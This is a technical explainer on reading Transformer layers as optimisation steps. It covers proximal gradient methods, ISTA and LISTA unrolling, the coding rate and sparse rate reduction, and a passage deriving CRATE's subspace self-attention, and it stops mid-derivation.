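# Transformer layers as optimisation steps: CRATE and the Probabilistic Transformer

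## What it means to read a layer as an optimisation step

The Transformer, the neural network architecture used in most large language models, turns its input into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word in text, or a patch of an image). It passes the list through a stack of layers that all have the same form, which its designers reached mostly by experience and trial. In a smaller line of research, researchers instead derive the layers from an optimisation problem. They choose a quantity that should be small for a good set of token vectors, pick a known algorithm for minimising it, and make each iteration of the algorithm one layer. Some choices of quantity and algorithm give a network that looks a lot like a Transformer. Two architectures of this kind are CRATE, which starts from the compression of token vectors, and the Probabilistic Transformer, which starts from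 a statistical model of how the words in a sentence depend on each other.

### The standard layer

We represent the tokens as the columns of a matrix $X = [x_1, \dots, x_n]$, where each column has $d$ numbers. A standard Transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

Attention runs in several parallel heads. A head has three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, each with $p$ rows and $d$ columns, where $p$ is usually much smaller than $d$. They turn a token into a query $Qx_i$, a key $Kx_i$ and a value $Vx_i$. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of the query of one and the key of the other, and the softmax function turns the scores of token $i$ into positive weights that add up to one:

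$$s_{ij} = \frac{(Qx_i)^\top (Kx_j)}{\sqrt{p}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

Two tokens with scores 2 and 0 get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} V x_j$. (In models that generate text, a mask limits the sum to tokens at or before position $i$.) Each head $h$ also has an output matrix $O_h$, which maps its result back to $d$ dimensions. The block then adds the results of all heads to the old token vector, and this addition is the residual connection:

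$$u_i = x_i + \sum_h O_h \sum_j a^{h}_{ij} V_h x_j.$$

The feed-forward block does the same with a small two-layer network, $x_i^{\text{new}} = u_i + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 u_i + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. In most recent models, layer normalisation rescales the vectors on their way into each block:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta,$$

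with $m$ and $v$ the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ learned vectors, $\odot$ entry-by-entry multiplication and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formulas above leave it out to stay readable. Nothing in this design links the four matrices of a head to one another, and training sets them separately in every layer. Layers that come out of a derivation usually have less freedom than that.

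### Objectives, gradient steps and proximal steps

An objective, which papers in this area also call an energy or a cost, is a function that gives every candidate answer a number, with lower numbers for better answers. The simplest way to lower a smooth objective $f$ is a gradient step, $x \leftarrow x - \eta \nabla f(x)$, which moves $x$ a short way in the direction of steepest descent, with $\eta$ as the step size. A residual connection also adds a correction to the old value, and much of the optimisation reading is based on that resemblance.

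Many useful objectives have a kink somewhere, as $|x|$ does at zero, and a kink has no gradient. The usual remedy is to split the objective into a smooth part $f$ and a remaining part $g$, take a gradient step on $f$, and then deal with $g$ through its proximal operator. Parikh and Boyd (2013), in *Proximal Algorithms*, define this as

$$\mathrm{prox}_{\eta g}(v) = \arg\min_x \; g(x) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert x - v\rVert^2,$$

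a compromise between making $g$ small and staying close to $v$. The full update is $x \leftarrow \mathrm{prox}_{\eta g}(x - \eta\nabla f(x))$. When $f$ and $g$ are both convex (bowl-shaped, roughly), the points that this update leaves where they are turn out to be exactly the minimisers of $f + g$. The step size matters, though. Let $L$ bound how fast the gradient of $f$ can change. For $\eta \le 1/L$, each update minimises an upper bound on the objective that touches it at the current point, so the objective can't go up. Parikh and Boyd note that the method still converges for steps up to $2/L$. Past that the guarantee is gone.

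The notes for Stanford's optimisation course CME 307 derive a closed form for the proximal operator of $g(x) = \lambda|x|$ in three cases. If the minimiser is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives $x = v - \eta\lambda$. If it is negative, the same calculation gives $x = v + \eta\lambda$. Otherwise it is zero, which happens when $|v| \le \eta\lambda$. The three cases combine into soft thresholding, $S_\theta(v) = \mathrm{sign}(v)\max(|v| - \theta, 0)$ with $\theta = \eta\lambda$, which moves each number towards zero by $\theta$, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is at most $\theta$.

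A simple example is minimising $\tfrac12(x-1)^2 + 0.3|x|$ over a single number $x$, starting from $x = 0$ with step size 0.5. The gradient step sends $x$ to $0.5x + 0.5$, and the thresholding step then subtracts $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$.

| Layer | After the gradient step | After soft thresholding | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.525 | 0.270 |
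| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.6125 | 0.259 |
| limit | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.255 |

Each row is one "layer", and each halves the distance from $x$ to the answer, 0.7. The penalty produces sparse answers because the threshold sets small values to exactly zero. If the target were 0.2 instead of 1, the first gradient step would give 0.1, the threshold would cut that to zero, and $x$ would stay at zero in every later layer.

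Layers with the same formula can do better or worse with a step size other than 0.5. With step size 1, the first layer reaches 0.7. With step size 2.5, the first layer jumps to 1.75, where the objective is 0.806, higher than at the start. The second layer returns to 0, and the sequence keeps alternating between 1.75 and 0.

### Unrolling: from ISTA to LISTA

The same two moves, applied to vectors, solve a problem called sparse coding: rebuild a signal from as few building blocks as possible. Given an input $y$ (the pixels of an image patch, say) and a dictionary matrix $D$ whose columns are the building blocks, find coefficients $c$ that minimise $\tfrac12\lVert y - Dc\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, pushes them towards zero. ISTA, the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm,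 is the proximal gradient method for this objective:

$$c \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(c + \eta D^\top(y - Dc)\big) = S_\theta(By + Mc), \qquad B = \eta D^\top,\quad M = I - \eta D^\top D.$$

In the form on the right, one iteration consists of two matrix multiplications, an addition and a fixed nonlinearity, so it is a neural network layer. The threshold $\theta$ must include the step size. *Algorithm Unrolling*, a widely read review by Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), gives the threshold as $\lambda$ alone, omitting the step size. In the scalar example, this error would make the iteration converge to 0.4, the solution for twice the penalty.

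The matrix $M$ makes the coefficients compete. If the dictionary holds two nearly identical edge detectors, an edge in the image matches both. A layer without $M$ would switch both on, whereas with $M$ the better match suppresses the other.

In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) turned a fixed number of ISTA iterations into a network called LISTA, for learned ISTA. They treated $B$, $M$ and $\theta$ as trainable weights and trained the network to reproduce optimal codes computed by a slower solver. On 10-by-10-pixel patches of natural images with 100 coefficients, one iteration of LISTA reduced the squared error to 1.50. FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA, had an error of 21 after one iteration and needed 18 iterations to match LISTA's result. With 400 coefficients, FISTA needed 35 iterations to match one of LISTA's. LISTA is faster because it only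 has to work for inputs like the training patches, whereas ISTA has to work for any input. Gregor and LeCun acknowledged that LISTA has no guarantee of converging to the true optimum if it is run for more steps than it had in training.

Any iterative algorithm can be unrolled in the same way: each iteration becomes a layer, a fixed number of layers make a network, and training sets the constants. The choice of algorithm shapes the layer. *Frank-Wolfe Network* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) unrolls the Frank-Wolfe method for a related coding problem and gets a nonlinearity that resembles pooling instead of ISTA's soft thresholding. CRATE uses an ISTA step where a standard Transformer has its feed-forward block.

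Training can remove the properties that make a layer an optimisation step. In ISTA the matrix $M$ is symmetric by construction. Training can make it asymmetric, and then the linear part of the layer is no longer a plain gradient step on any function. Gregor and LeCun used the same $M$ in every layer, but many later networks learn separate constants for each layer. *Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025) points out that each layer may then be a step on a different objective, with no single problem that the whole network is solving. However, it also reports a result by Chen and colleagues that limits how far LISTA can depart from ISTA. If LISTA's output converges to the true code on noiseless data as layers are added, its matrices must approach the relation $M = I - BD$, which ISTA satisfies exactly. Related theorems prove that weights with fast convergence exist, but they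 don't show that ordinary training finds them.

### Optimising the tokens and optimising the weights

Two optimisations are at work in a network like this. Training changes the weights, over a whole dataset, to reduce a loss such as the error in predicting the next word. The forward pass, the computation from input to output, holds the weights fixed and changes the tokens of one particular input, layer by layer. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, write the two as nested problems. In the notation used here, with $X_0$ for the input tokens, $W$ for the weights and $E$ for the objective of the forward pass:

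$$X^*(W, X_0) = \arg\min_X E(X; W, X_0), \qquad W^* = \arg\min_W \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S \ell_s\big(\psi(X^*(W, X_{0,s}))\big).$$

$\psi$ turns the final tokens into a prediction, $\ell_s$ is the training loss on example $s$, and $S$ is the number of examples. A real network has finitely many layers and reaches $X^*$ only approximately. The weights fix the shape of $E$, so training in effect determines which objective the forward pass optimises.

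The usual training loss has no term that makes $E$ decrease from layer to layer. If a rise in $E$ at the middle layers improved the model's predictions, training would favour it. A designer can choose to add a term for this decrease, and Shlezinger and colleagues describe networks trained on the original objective itself or on losses at intermediate layers.

It therefore helps to keep three claims apart:

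1. The layer is derivable from an objective. Some function of the tokens, together with some algorithm for lowering it, yields the layer's formula, perhaps after approximations.
2. A trained model of that design decreases the objective from layer to layer on real inputs, with the weights that training has given it.
3. Standard Transformers do so too, though nobody designed them to.

Algebra can show that a layer is derivable as an optimisation step, but whether a trained model descends has to be measured. The scalar example with step size 2.5 uses the right formula and still fails to descend. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, observe that Transformers built by unrolling also do not descend steadily once trained. They say this is because the learned weights need not meet the conditions of the descent proof, and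 because the architecture does not account for the nested problem that its training creates.

For standard Transformers the gap is wider, because the derivation is incomplete. Yang and colleagues derived something close to softmax attention from an energy function, but they left layer normalisation and residual connections out of their main argument and reduced the feed-forward block to one matrix and a ReLU. They also needed a symmetric matrix where a standard head uses the product $Q^\top K$, which need not be symmetric.

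Ordinary models have also been measured, but the results are hard to interpret. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a standard 24-layer language model, to classify film reviews, and computed the classification loss at every layer. The loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at layer 19. When they added a training constraint that each layer must reduce the expected loss by a set fraction, the loss fell smoothly across the layers, and the model also handled noisy inputs better. So ordinary training had not made the task loss fall steadily from layer to layer. Some other function might still have decreased at every layer, but one can construct such a function after the fact for almost any path the tokens take. The claim that a standard Transformer's layers are optimisation steps is therefore only meaningful if the objective is specified in advance.

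A similar-sounding claim, from a separate body of work, is that Transformers learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent. In that work, the objective is a regression loss on those examples, typically the squared error of a linear fit, and the variables being optimised are the fit's coefficients, which the network never writes out explicitly. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers on prompts full of synthetic regression examples and compared the predictions at each layer with the iterations of known algorithms. The predictions matched a form of Newton's method, which uses the loss's curvature as well as its gradient, at about three iterations per middle layer; some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. Researchers disagreed at the time over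 whether language models trained on ordinary text do anything similar. CRATE and the Probabilistic Transformer don't depend on the answer, because their objectives are functions of the token vectors themselves and are defined for any input, including prompts with no examples to learn from.

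## Compression as an objective: the coding rate and sparse rate reduction

CRATE's objective is based on how many bits it takes to store the token vectors. A matrix of token vectors scores well if a general-purpose code would need many bits to store it, but a code built around a few learned subspaces (lines and planes through the origin, and their higher-dimensional counterparts) would need few. The objective also favours matrices with few non-zero entries.

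### The coding rate

Real numbers have endless digits, so any practical code for vectors has to accept some error. In information theory, the rate-distortion function is the smallest average number of bits per vector that keeps the expected squared error within a chosen limit $\varepsilon^2$. Most distributions have no known formula for it. Gaussian data do, and the coding rate is an approximation to that formula which is easier to differentiate. For $n$ tokens of $d$ numbers each,

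$$R(X) = \frac12\log\det\Big(I + \frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}\,XX^\top\Big).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the coding rate is measured in bits. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by the group behind CRATE, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) derive the formula by counting balls. Suppose the tokens average to zero. Their covariance is then $XX^\top/n$, which describes an ellipsoid that contains most of them. A squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, spread evenly over the $d$ coordinates, adds $\varepsilon^2/d$ to the variance in every direction. The volume of the enlarged ellipsoid is proportional to $\sqrt{\det(\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{d}I + \tfrac1n XX^\top)}$, and the volume of a single error ball is proportional to $\sqrt{\det(\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{d}I)}$. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly the number of balls that cover the ellipsoid. Each token can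 be stored as the number of the ball it falls in, and the logarithm of the ratio is the length of that number.

The formula is easier to read in terms of the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of $XX^\top$, which measure how much the tokens vary along each principal direction:

$$R(X) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^d \log\Big(1 + \frac{d\,\mu_i}{n\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

A direction in which the tokens vary much less than the permitted error adds almost nothing to $R$. Where they vary a lot, doubling the variance adds only about half a bit. So for a fixed total variance, $R$ is highest when the tokens spread evenly over all directions and lowest when they all lie on one line.

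The choice of $\varepsilon$ determines how much detail the code preserves. The rate falls to zero when $\varepsilon$ is so large that one ball covers everything, while a tiny $\varepsilon$ means every token needs its own ball. Buchanan and colleagues illustrate the range in between with 358 noisy points from two lines and a plane in three-dimensional space, grouped to make the total code as short as possible. With $\varepsilon$ near the noise level, the best grouping had three clusters, the correct number. The change from one regime to the next was sharp, and they know of no rigorous explanation for it.

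The approximation is accurate only for small $\varepsilon$. *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact Gaussian rate reaches zero once $\varepsilon^2$ equals the total variance, because guessing the mean every time is then accurate enough. The log-determinant formula is still positive at that point. The paper proves that the formula exceeds the exact rate by at most half a bit per dimension. According to the textbook, the formula gives exactly the rate of the same Gaussian after adding noise of variance $\varepsilon^2/d$ to each coordinate.

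$R$ also leaves out part of the code length. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (Yu, Chan and colleagues, 2020) takes the formula from a 2007 paper on clustering by Ma and colleagues, in which the code for the whole set has length $\frac{n+d}{2}\log\det(\cdot)$. Dividing by $n$ gives $R$ only if $n$ is much larger than $d$. That holds for a large dataset, but a single image or sentence often has fewer tokens than each token has dimensions. For CRATE, it is safer to treat $R$ as a smooth measure of spread than as a literal file size.

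### From labelled classes to learned subspaces

Yu, Chan and colleagues made the coding rate into a training objective for classification, which they named maximal coding rate reduction. In their setting a column of $X$ stands for a whole image. With $X_k$ for the $n_k$ columns that belong to class $k$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\Delta R = R(X) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}R(X_k).$$

The first term pushes all the images apart, and the second squeezes each class into as few directions as possible. Longer vectors raise $\Delta R$, so its values are only comparable when the vectors' lengths are fixed. Yu, Chan and colleagues proved that, under this constraint, the classes occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces at the optimum, provided $d$ is at least the sum of the dimensions allowed to the classes. If $\varepsilon$ is also small enough, each class fills all the dimensions allowed to it.

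This objective says nothing about architecture. In the 2020 experiments it was simply the loss for a ResNet-18, a conventional image network. The next step was to move it into the forward pass. The resulting network, ReduNet, appeared in *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020), and then in fuller form in Chan and Yu (2021), *ReduNet*. Each of its layers is a gradient ascent step on $\Delta R$. For a column $x$ in class $k$ the step is

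$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\Big(Ex - \frac{n_k}{n}C_k x\Big), \qquad E = \alpha(I + \alpha XX^\top)^{-1},\quad C_k = \alpha_k(I + \alpha_k X_kX_k^\top)^{-1},$$

with $\alpha = d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ and $\alpha_k = d/(n_k\varepsilon^2)$, after which the layer rescales $x$ to length one. $E$ moves $x$ towards directions that the dataset as a whole uses little. The term with $C_k$ removes the part of $x$ that sticks out of its class's subspace. A new image has no label, so the layer estimates its class with a softmax that favours classes for which $C_kx$ is small.

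Unusually, ReduNet does not have to be trained. The training data determine $E$ and every $C_k$ directly, one layer after another, without backpropagation (the standard procedure for computing how each weight affects the loss), though Chan and Yu allow for fine-tuning afterwards. In a demonstration in the textbook, a 2,000-layer ReduNet pulled three noisy clusters on a sphere into three tight groups about 90 degrees apart, though a couple of hundred layers would have been enough. But the construction needs class labels and a matrix inverse for every class in every layer, and it never became competitive on large datasets, as CRATE's designers acknowledge.

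CRATE applies rate reduction to the tokens of a single input instead of the images of a dataset. Tokens have no class labels, since nobody sorts image patches or words into groups beforehand. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, therefore replaced the classes with $K$ learned subspaces ($K$ is a number here, not the key matrix). A matrix $U_k$ with $d$ rows and $p$ orthonormal columns (of length one and at right angles to each other) describes each subspace, and $U_k^\top X$ holds the coordinates of the tokens within it. The within-subspace rate adds up the coding rates of these projections:

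$$R^c(X \mid U) = \sum_{k=1}^K R(U_k^\top X) = \frac12\sum_{k=1}^K \log\det\Big(I + \frac{p}{n\varepsilon^2}\,U_k^\top XX^\top U_k\Big).$$

The full objective, sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

$$R(X) - R^c(X\mid U) - \lambda\lVert X\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert X\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. In practice the sum of absolute values, $\lVert X\rVert_1$, stands in for the count, as in sparse coding. CRATE's attention block comes from an approximate gradient step on $R^c$. Ordinary backpropagation learns the subspaces, with a separate set for each layer, so the objective itself changes from layer to layer.

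### A worked example

A small example has two tokens in two dimensions, with $\varepsilon = 1$, natural logarithms, and the two coordinate axes as subspaces. Then $d = n = K = 2$ and $p = 1$, so the factor in front of $XX^\top$ is 1 in $R$ and ½ in $R^c$. For the tokens $e_1 = (1,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1)$, $XX^\top$ is the identity, so $R = \frac12\ln 4$. Each axis contributes $\frac12\ln 1.5$ to the within-subspace rate.

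| Tokens | $R$ | $R^c$ | Difference | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1, e_2$ | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 2 |
| $e_1, e_1$ | 0.549 | 0.347 | 0.203 | 2 |
| $e_1, e_2$ rotated by 45° | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 4 |

(The differences are rounded from the exact values.) Two identical tokens take fewer bits to store by either measure, but the overall rate drops by more than the within-subspace rate, so the pair that uses both axes scores better on the objective. The term $R(X)$ thus discourages all tokens from collapsing onto one another.

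The last row shows why rate reduction needs the sparsity term. In a longer version of the CRATE paper, subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) note that rotating the tokens and the subspaces together never changes the difference between the two rates. In this example, rotating the tokens alone doesn't change it either. The rotated tokens lie on neither axis but still score 0.288, because both rates depend on $X$ only through $XX^\top$, which is the identity in either case. The sparsity term does change. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and absolute values instead of the count, the penalty is 0.2 for the original pair and 0.283 for the rotated one, so the objective falls from 0.088 to 0.005.

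The difference of 0.288 comes from the larger error that $R^c$ allows, not from knowing the subspaces. $R$ allows a total squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ per token, while $R^c$ allows $\varepsilon^2$ in each subspace, which is twice as much here. If both are allowed the same total error, $R^c$ for $e_1, e_2$ rises to 0.693 and the difference disappears, as it also does for $e_1, e_1$. More generally, when orthogonal subspaces fill the whole space, Fischer's determinant inequality implies that coding within them cannot give a lower rate than $R$ at equal error.

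The older objective with class labels doesn't have this problem. If the two tokens are in different classes, its difference is 0.144 for $e_1, e_2$ and zero for $e_1, e_1$, at the same permitted error throughout. The labels allow a real reduction in code length because the code for a token only has to cover its own class, whereas $R^c$ codes every token in every subspace. Sparse rate reduction still ranks the token sets sensibly, but it tracks actual code length less closely than its name suggests. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the exact Gaussian rate of all three sets is zero anyway, since the total variance is also 1.

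### Three premises

Sparse rate reduction is a reasonable objective only if the data lie near a mixture of low-dimensional Gaussians, or a network can bring them there. Buchanan and colleagues argue that this assumption is not very restrictive, because mixtures of Gaussians can closely approximate most distributions. But the approximation may need a great many components, and CRATE has only one subspace per attention head, which weakens the argument. They also point out that a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given covariance, so treating data as Gaussian gives a worst-case rate. They concede in their textbook that raw images, audio and text rarely fit the model directly and usually have curved structure. They treat the mixture as a target and use the network to transform the data until they fit it.

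Yu, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of an input are not independent draws from the mixture, and that the dependence between them, such as which words occur together, carries much of the information. They assume only that each token individually follows the mixture. The true coding rate of the set is then impossible to compute, so they offer $R^c$ as an upper bound. Neither rate changes when the tokens are reordered, so word order can affect the objective only through position information already in the vectors.

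A second premise is that compressed and sparse representations are good. The best early evidence comes from classification with faulty labels. Yu, Chan and colleagues compared rate reduction with the usual cross-entropy loss by training the same ResNet-18 architecture with each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they randomly corrupted half of the training labels, rate reduction reached 84.3% accuracy and cross-entropy 60.4%. With a tenth corrupted, the two were almost level, at 91.2% and 90.9%. They could not explain why rate reduction was more robust. The objective did less well without labels, because $R$ grew too quickly and training got stuck at a local maximum, with a clustering accuracy of 57%. Rescaling the terms raised that to 68%, but the features learned with labels gave over 99% on the training images. CRATE has no token labels either, but a task loss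 helps guide its training.

Ordinary classifiers are evidence against the premise, at least as a general account of good representations. Late in training they tend to show neural collapse, in which all images of a class shrink to nearly a single point. Rate reduction instead favours spreading each class across all the dimensions of a subspace, and Yu, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that the two conflict. They reply that neural collapse concerns one vector per image, while CRATE represents an image by many tokens. The textbook adds that collapsed features throw away information that other tasks, such as segmenting or generating images, would need. Both replies are fair, but they imply that good classification doesn't require this kind of representation. Experiments are needed to establish whether a better score on the objective goes with better generalisation.

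Sparsity makes the code more compact and may make the coordinates easier to interpret. These are the reasons to want it, since rotating the tokens loses no information and a linear classifier can absorb the rotation into its weights.

The third premise is that the subspaces are nearly orthogonal. If they overlap, $R^c$ counts the same variation more than once. In the worked example, if both subspaces were the first axis, the tokens $e_1, e_1$ would have a within-subspace rate of 0.693, more than their overall rate of 0.549. Orthogonality also limits the number of subspaces, since $K$ subspaces of dimension $p$ fit only if $Kp \le d$.

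This premise has strong theoretical support in the version with class labels. Besides the 2020 theorem about the best solution, the textbook presents results for a variant with a penalty on the size of the features. If that penalty is small enough, every local maximum has orthogonal classes, and gradient ascent from a random start almost surely ends at one. But these theorems treat the features as free variables and the classes as given. In CRATE the task loss shapes the subspaces, and no theorem of this kind covers them, so the support is empirical. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues compared the learned $U_k$ within each layer of a trained model and found them approximately orthogonal to one another, more so in deeper layers. They scaled every column to length one beforehand, so the comparison does not show whether the trained matrices are orthonormal, as the formula for $R^c$ assumes.

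## From the coding rate to attention: how CRATE is derived

CRATE splits its objective into two parts and gives each its own block. The attention block takes a step that lowers the within-subspace rate $R^c(X\mid U)$. The ReLU block then aims to keep $R(X)$ high and the number of non-zero entries low. Yu and colleagues call this alternation perhaps the simplest choice. A gradient step on the whole objective would be harder, partly because it needs the matrix inverses that limited ReduNet to small datasets.

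Getting from this plan to the finished layer takes several more steps. Some are exact algebra, some are approximations that hold only under certain conditions, and others are design choices that don't follow from the mathematics.

### The exact gradient

Let $Y_k = U_k^\top X$ be the coordinates of the tokens in subspace $k$, and let $\gamma = p/(n\varepsilon^2)$. The within-subspace rate is then

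$$R^c = \frac12\sum_{k=1}^K \log\det\big(I + \gamma\, Y_k^\top Y_k\big).$$

(The earlier formula had $Y_kY_k^\top$ here. The two products have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the determinants agree.) A small change $dM$ in a matrix $M$ changes $\log\det M$ by $\mathrm{tr}(M^{-1}dM)$. Applying this to each term, and using the chain rule to get from $Y_k$ back to $X$, gives

$$\nabla R^c(X) = \gamma\sum_{k=1}^K U_k Y_k\big(I + \gamma\, Y_k^\top Y_k\big)^{-1}.$$

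This is an identity, and the objective depends on the tokens only through $U_k^\top X$. Each attention head therefore uses a single matrix where a standard head has separate $Q$, $K$ and $V$ matrices. Yu and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2021 that making the three matrices equal would be more sensible, and they present the derivation as mathematical confirmation. It confirms the suggestion at least for this objective.

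The singular values $\sigma$ of $Y_k$ show what a descent step $X - \kappa\nabla R^c$ does. Their squares measure how much the tokens vary along each direction of the subspace. If the subspaces are orthogonal to one another, the step changes each of them by

$$\sigma \;\to\; \sigma\Big(1 - \frac{\kappa\gamma}{1+\gamma\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The step multiplies weak directions by a factor close to $1-\kappa\gamma$ and leaves strong ones almost unchanged, treating small variation as noise and preserving the main structure.

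Yu and colleagues also adopt ReduNet's statistical interpretation of the gradient. Column $i$ of $Y_k(I+\gamma Y_k^\top Y_k)^{-1}$ equals $y_i - Y_kw_i$, where $y_i$ is the projected token and $w_i$ minimises $\lVert y_i - Y_kw\rVert^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2/\gamma$. This is a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) of one token on all the tokens of the input, including itself. The gradient step subtracts from each token a share of the part that the regression does not predict. The next steps of the derivation turn the coefficients in $w_i$, one for each token, into attention weights.

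### Truncating the inverse

The exact gradient needs the inverse of an $n\times n$ matrix for every head in every layer. To avoid it, Yu and colleagues use the Neumann series, $(I+A)^{-1} = I - A + A^2 - \dots$, and keep the first two terms:

$$\nabla R^c(X) \approx \gamma\sum_k U_kY_k \;-\; \gamma^2\sum_k U_kY_k\big(Y_k^\top Y_k\big).$$

The matrix $Y_k^\top Y_k$ holds the inner product of every pair of projected tokens, and these are CRATE's attention scores.

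The series converges only if $\gamma\sigma^2 < 1$ for every singular value. Yu and colleagues list conditions for their approximation as a whole: tokens of length one that lie close to the subspaces, orthonormal columns in each $U_k$, and subspaces that are nearly orthogonal to one another. None of these conditions guarantees convergence. When the series diverges, the truncated gradient can have the wrong sign. At $\gamma\sigma^2 = 4$, the exact gradient is $0.2\,\gamma\sigma$ and the truncated one is $-3\,\gamma\sigma$, so a step that should shrink the direction a little would stretch it a lot.

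The convergence condition is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the objective. Let $v_k$ be the average squared length of the tokens within subspace $k$. The largest of the $p$ squared singular values is at least their average, $nv_k/p$, so the largest $\gamma\sigma^2$ is at least $v_k/\varepsilon^2$. Convergence therefore requires $\varepsilon^2 > v_k$. But the exact Gaussian rate is already zero at an error that large, so the series converges only when there is nothing left to compress. In the cases of interest, the truncation therefore has no guarantee and is a poor numerical approximation. It still makes sense as a way to get a formula that has the right general shape and takes little compute.

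### The first-order term

The first term of the truncated gradient is $\gamma\big(\sum_k U_kU_k^\top\big)X$, which Yu and colleagues replace with $\gamma X$. Each $U_kU_k^\top$ projects onto one subspace. If the subspaces are mutually orthogonal and every token lies in one of them, the projections of each token add up to the token itself, so the replacement is exact. It is also exact for any tokens if the orthogonal subspaces together span the whole space. CRATE-Base, one of the image models they trained, has 12 heads of dimension 64 and 768-dimensional tokens, so its subspaces have just enough dimensions to span the space if they are orthogonal.

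When part of a token lies outside all the subspaces, exact descent on $R^c$ would leave that part unchanged, because the gradient has no component there. The approximate step shrinks it along with everything else, which is arguably an improvement for removing noise.

With this replacement, the descent step becomes

$$X - \kappa\nabla R^c(X) \approx (1-\kappa\gamma)X + \kappa\gamma^2\sum_k U_kY_k\big(Y_k^\top Y_k\big).$$

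So the derivation does yield a skip connection, though with a factor below one on the old tokens.

### Where the softmax comes from

The last change to the formula replaces the scores $Y_k^\top Y_k$ by their softmax, taken over each column. The result is multi-head subspace self-attention, MSSA:

$$\mathrm{SSA}_k(X) = U_k^\top X\;\mathrm{softmax}\big((U_k^\top X)^\top(U_k^\top X)\big), \qquad \mathrm{MSSA}(X) = \gamma\sum_{k=1}^K U_k\,\mathrm{SSA}_k(X),$$

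and the step reads $(1-\kappa\gamma)X + \kappa\gamma\,\mathrm{MSSA}(X)$.

The argument for the softmax is informal. The tokens of an input come from different subspaces, and Yu and colleagues want to denoise each token using only tokens from its own group, so they use the softmax to turn the similarities into a distribution that indicates group membership. They write this replacement with an approximation sign but give no bound on the error, and in general the similarity matrix and its softmax are not close. The replacement is a design choice that alters the step in at least three ways.

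First, the softmax gives positive weights to tokens that are orthogonal within a subspace, whereas in the truncated gradient such tokens have no effect on each other. A token with no component in subspace $k$ has the same score with every token, so that subspace's head outputs the plain average of all the tokens for it. This works against the stated aim of keeping the groups apart.

Second, the softmax makes a token's sign matter. A token and its negative lie on the same line, and $R^c$ does not change if one token flips its sign. The truncated gradient preserves this symmetry because two opposite tokens have a negative score, and the negative weight times the opposite vector still pushes the token along its own direction. Under the softmax, the opposite token gets a small positive weight and pulls the token in the opposite direction.

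The softmax, however, keeps the update bounded, because a softmax-weighted average is never longer than the longest token in it. The truncated term grows with the cube of the tokens' length, which causes the large errors at high $\gamma\sigma^2$.

The softmax selects more sharply when the tokens are longer. If they have length one, as the derivation assumes, every score lies between $-1$ and $1$. An image in these models has 196 patches and one extra token for classification, so no weight could then exceed about 4%. Yu and colleagues justify the unit length by pointing to layer normalisation, but layer normalisation at its usual starting values gives the entries of each token a variance of one, which makes the token's length $\sqrt d$, or about 28 for CRATE-Base. The code also divides the scores by $\sqrt p$, as a standard Transformer does, although the derivation has no such factor. With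 orthonormal $U_k$, a token of that length spread evenly over the heads has a score of $64/8 = 8$ with itself. If its scores with the other 196 tokens were zero, it would give itself about 94% of the weight. Changing the token length in this way is equivalent to choosing a different $\varepsilon$ in the coding rate, but it changes the softmax from averaging over nearly all the tokens to selecting among them.

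The first CRATE paper also offers a second route to a softmax, with a firmer basis. Yu and colleagues consider a single token $x$ that consists of a vector from one of the $K$ subspaces plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, and ask for the best estimate of the clean vector. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the token came from subspace $k$. If the noise is small, and if the mixture weights and the spreads of the Gaussians balance in such a way that no subspace starts with an advantage, the estimate is approximately

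$$\hat x \approx \sum_{k=1}^K \pi_k(x)\,U_kU_k^\top x, \qquad \pi(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\lVert U_1^\top x\rVert^2}{2s^2},\dots,\frac{\lVert U_K^\top x\rVert^2}{2s^2}\Big).$$

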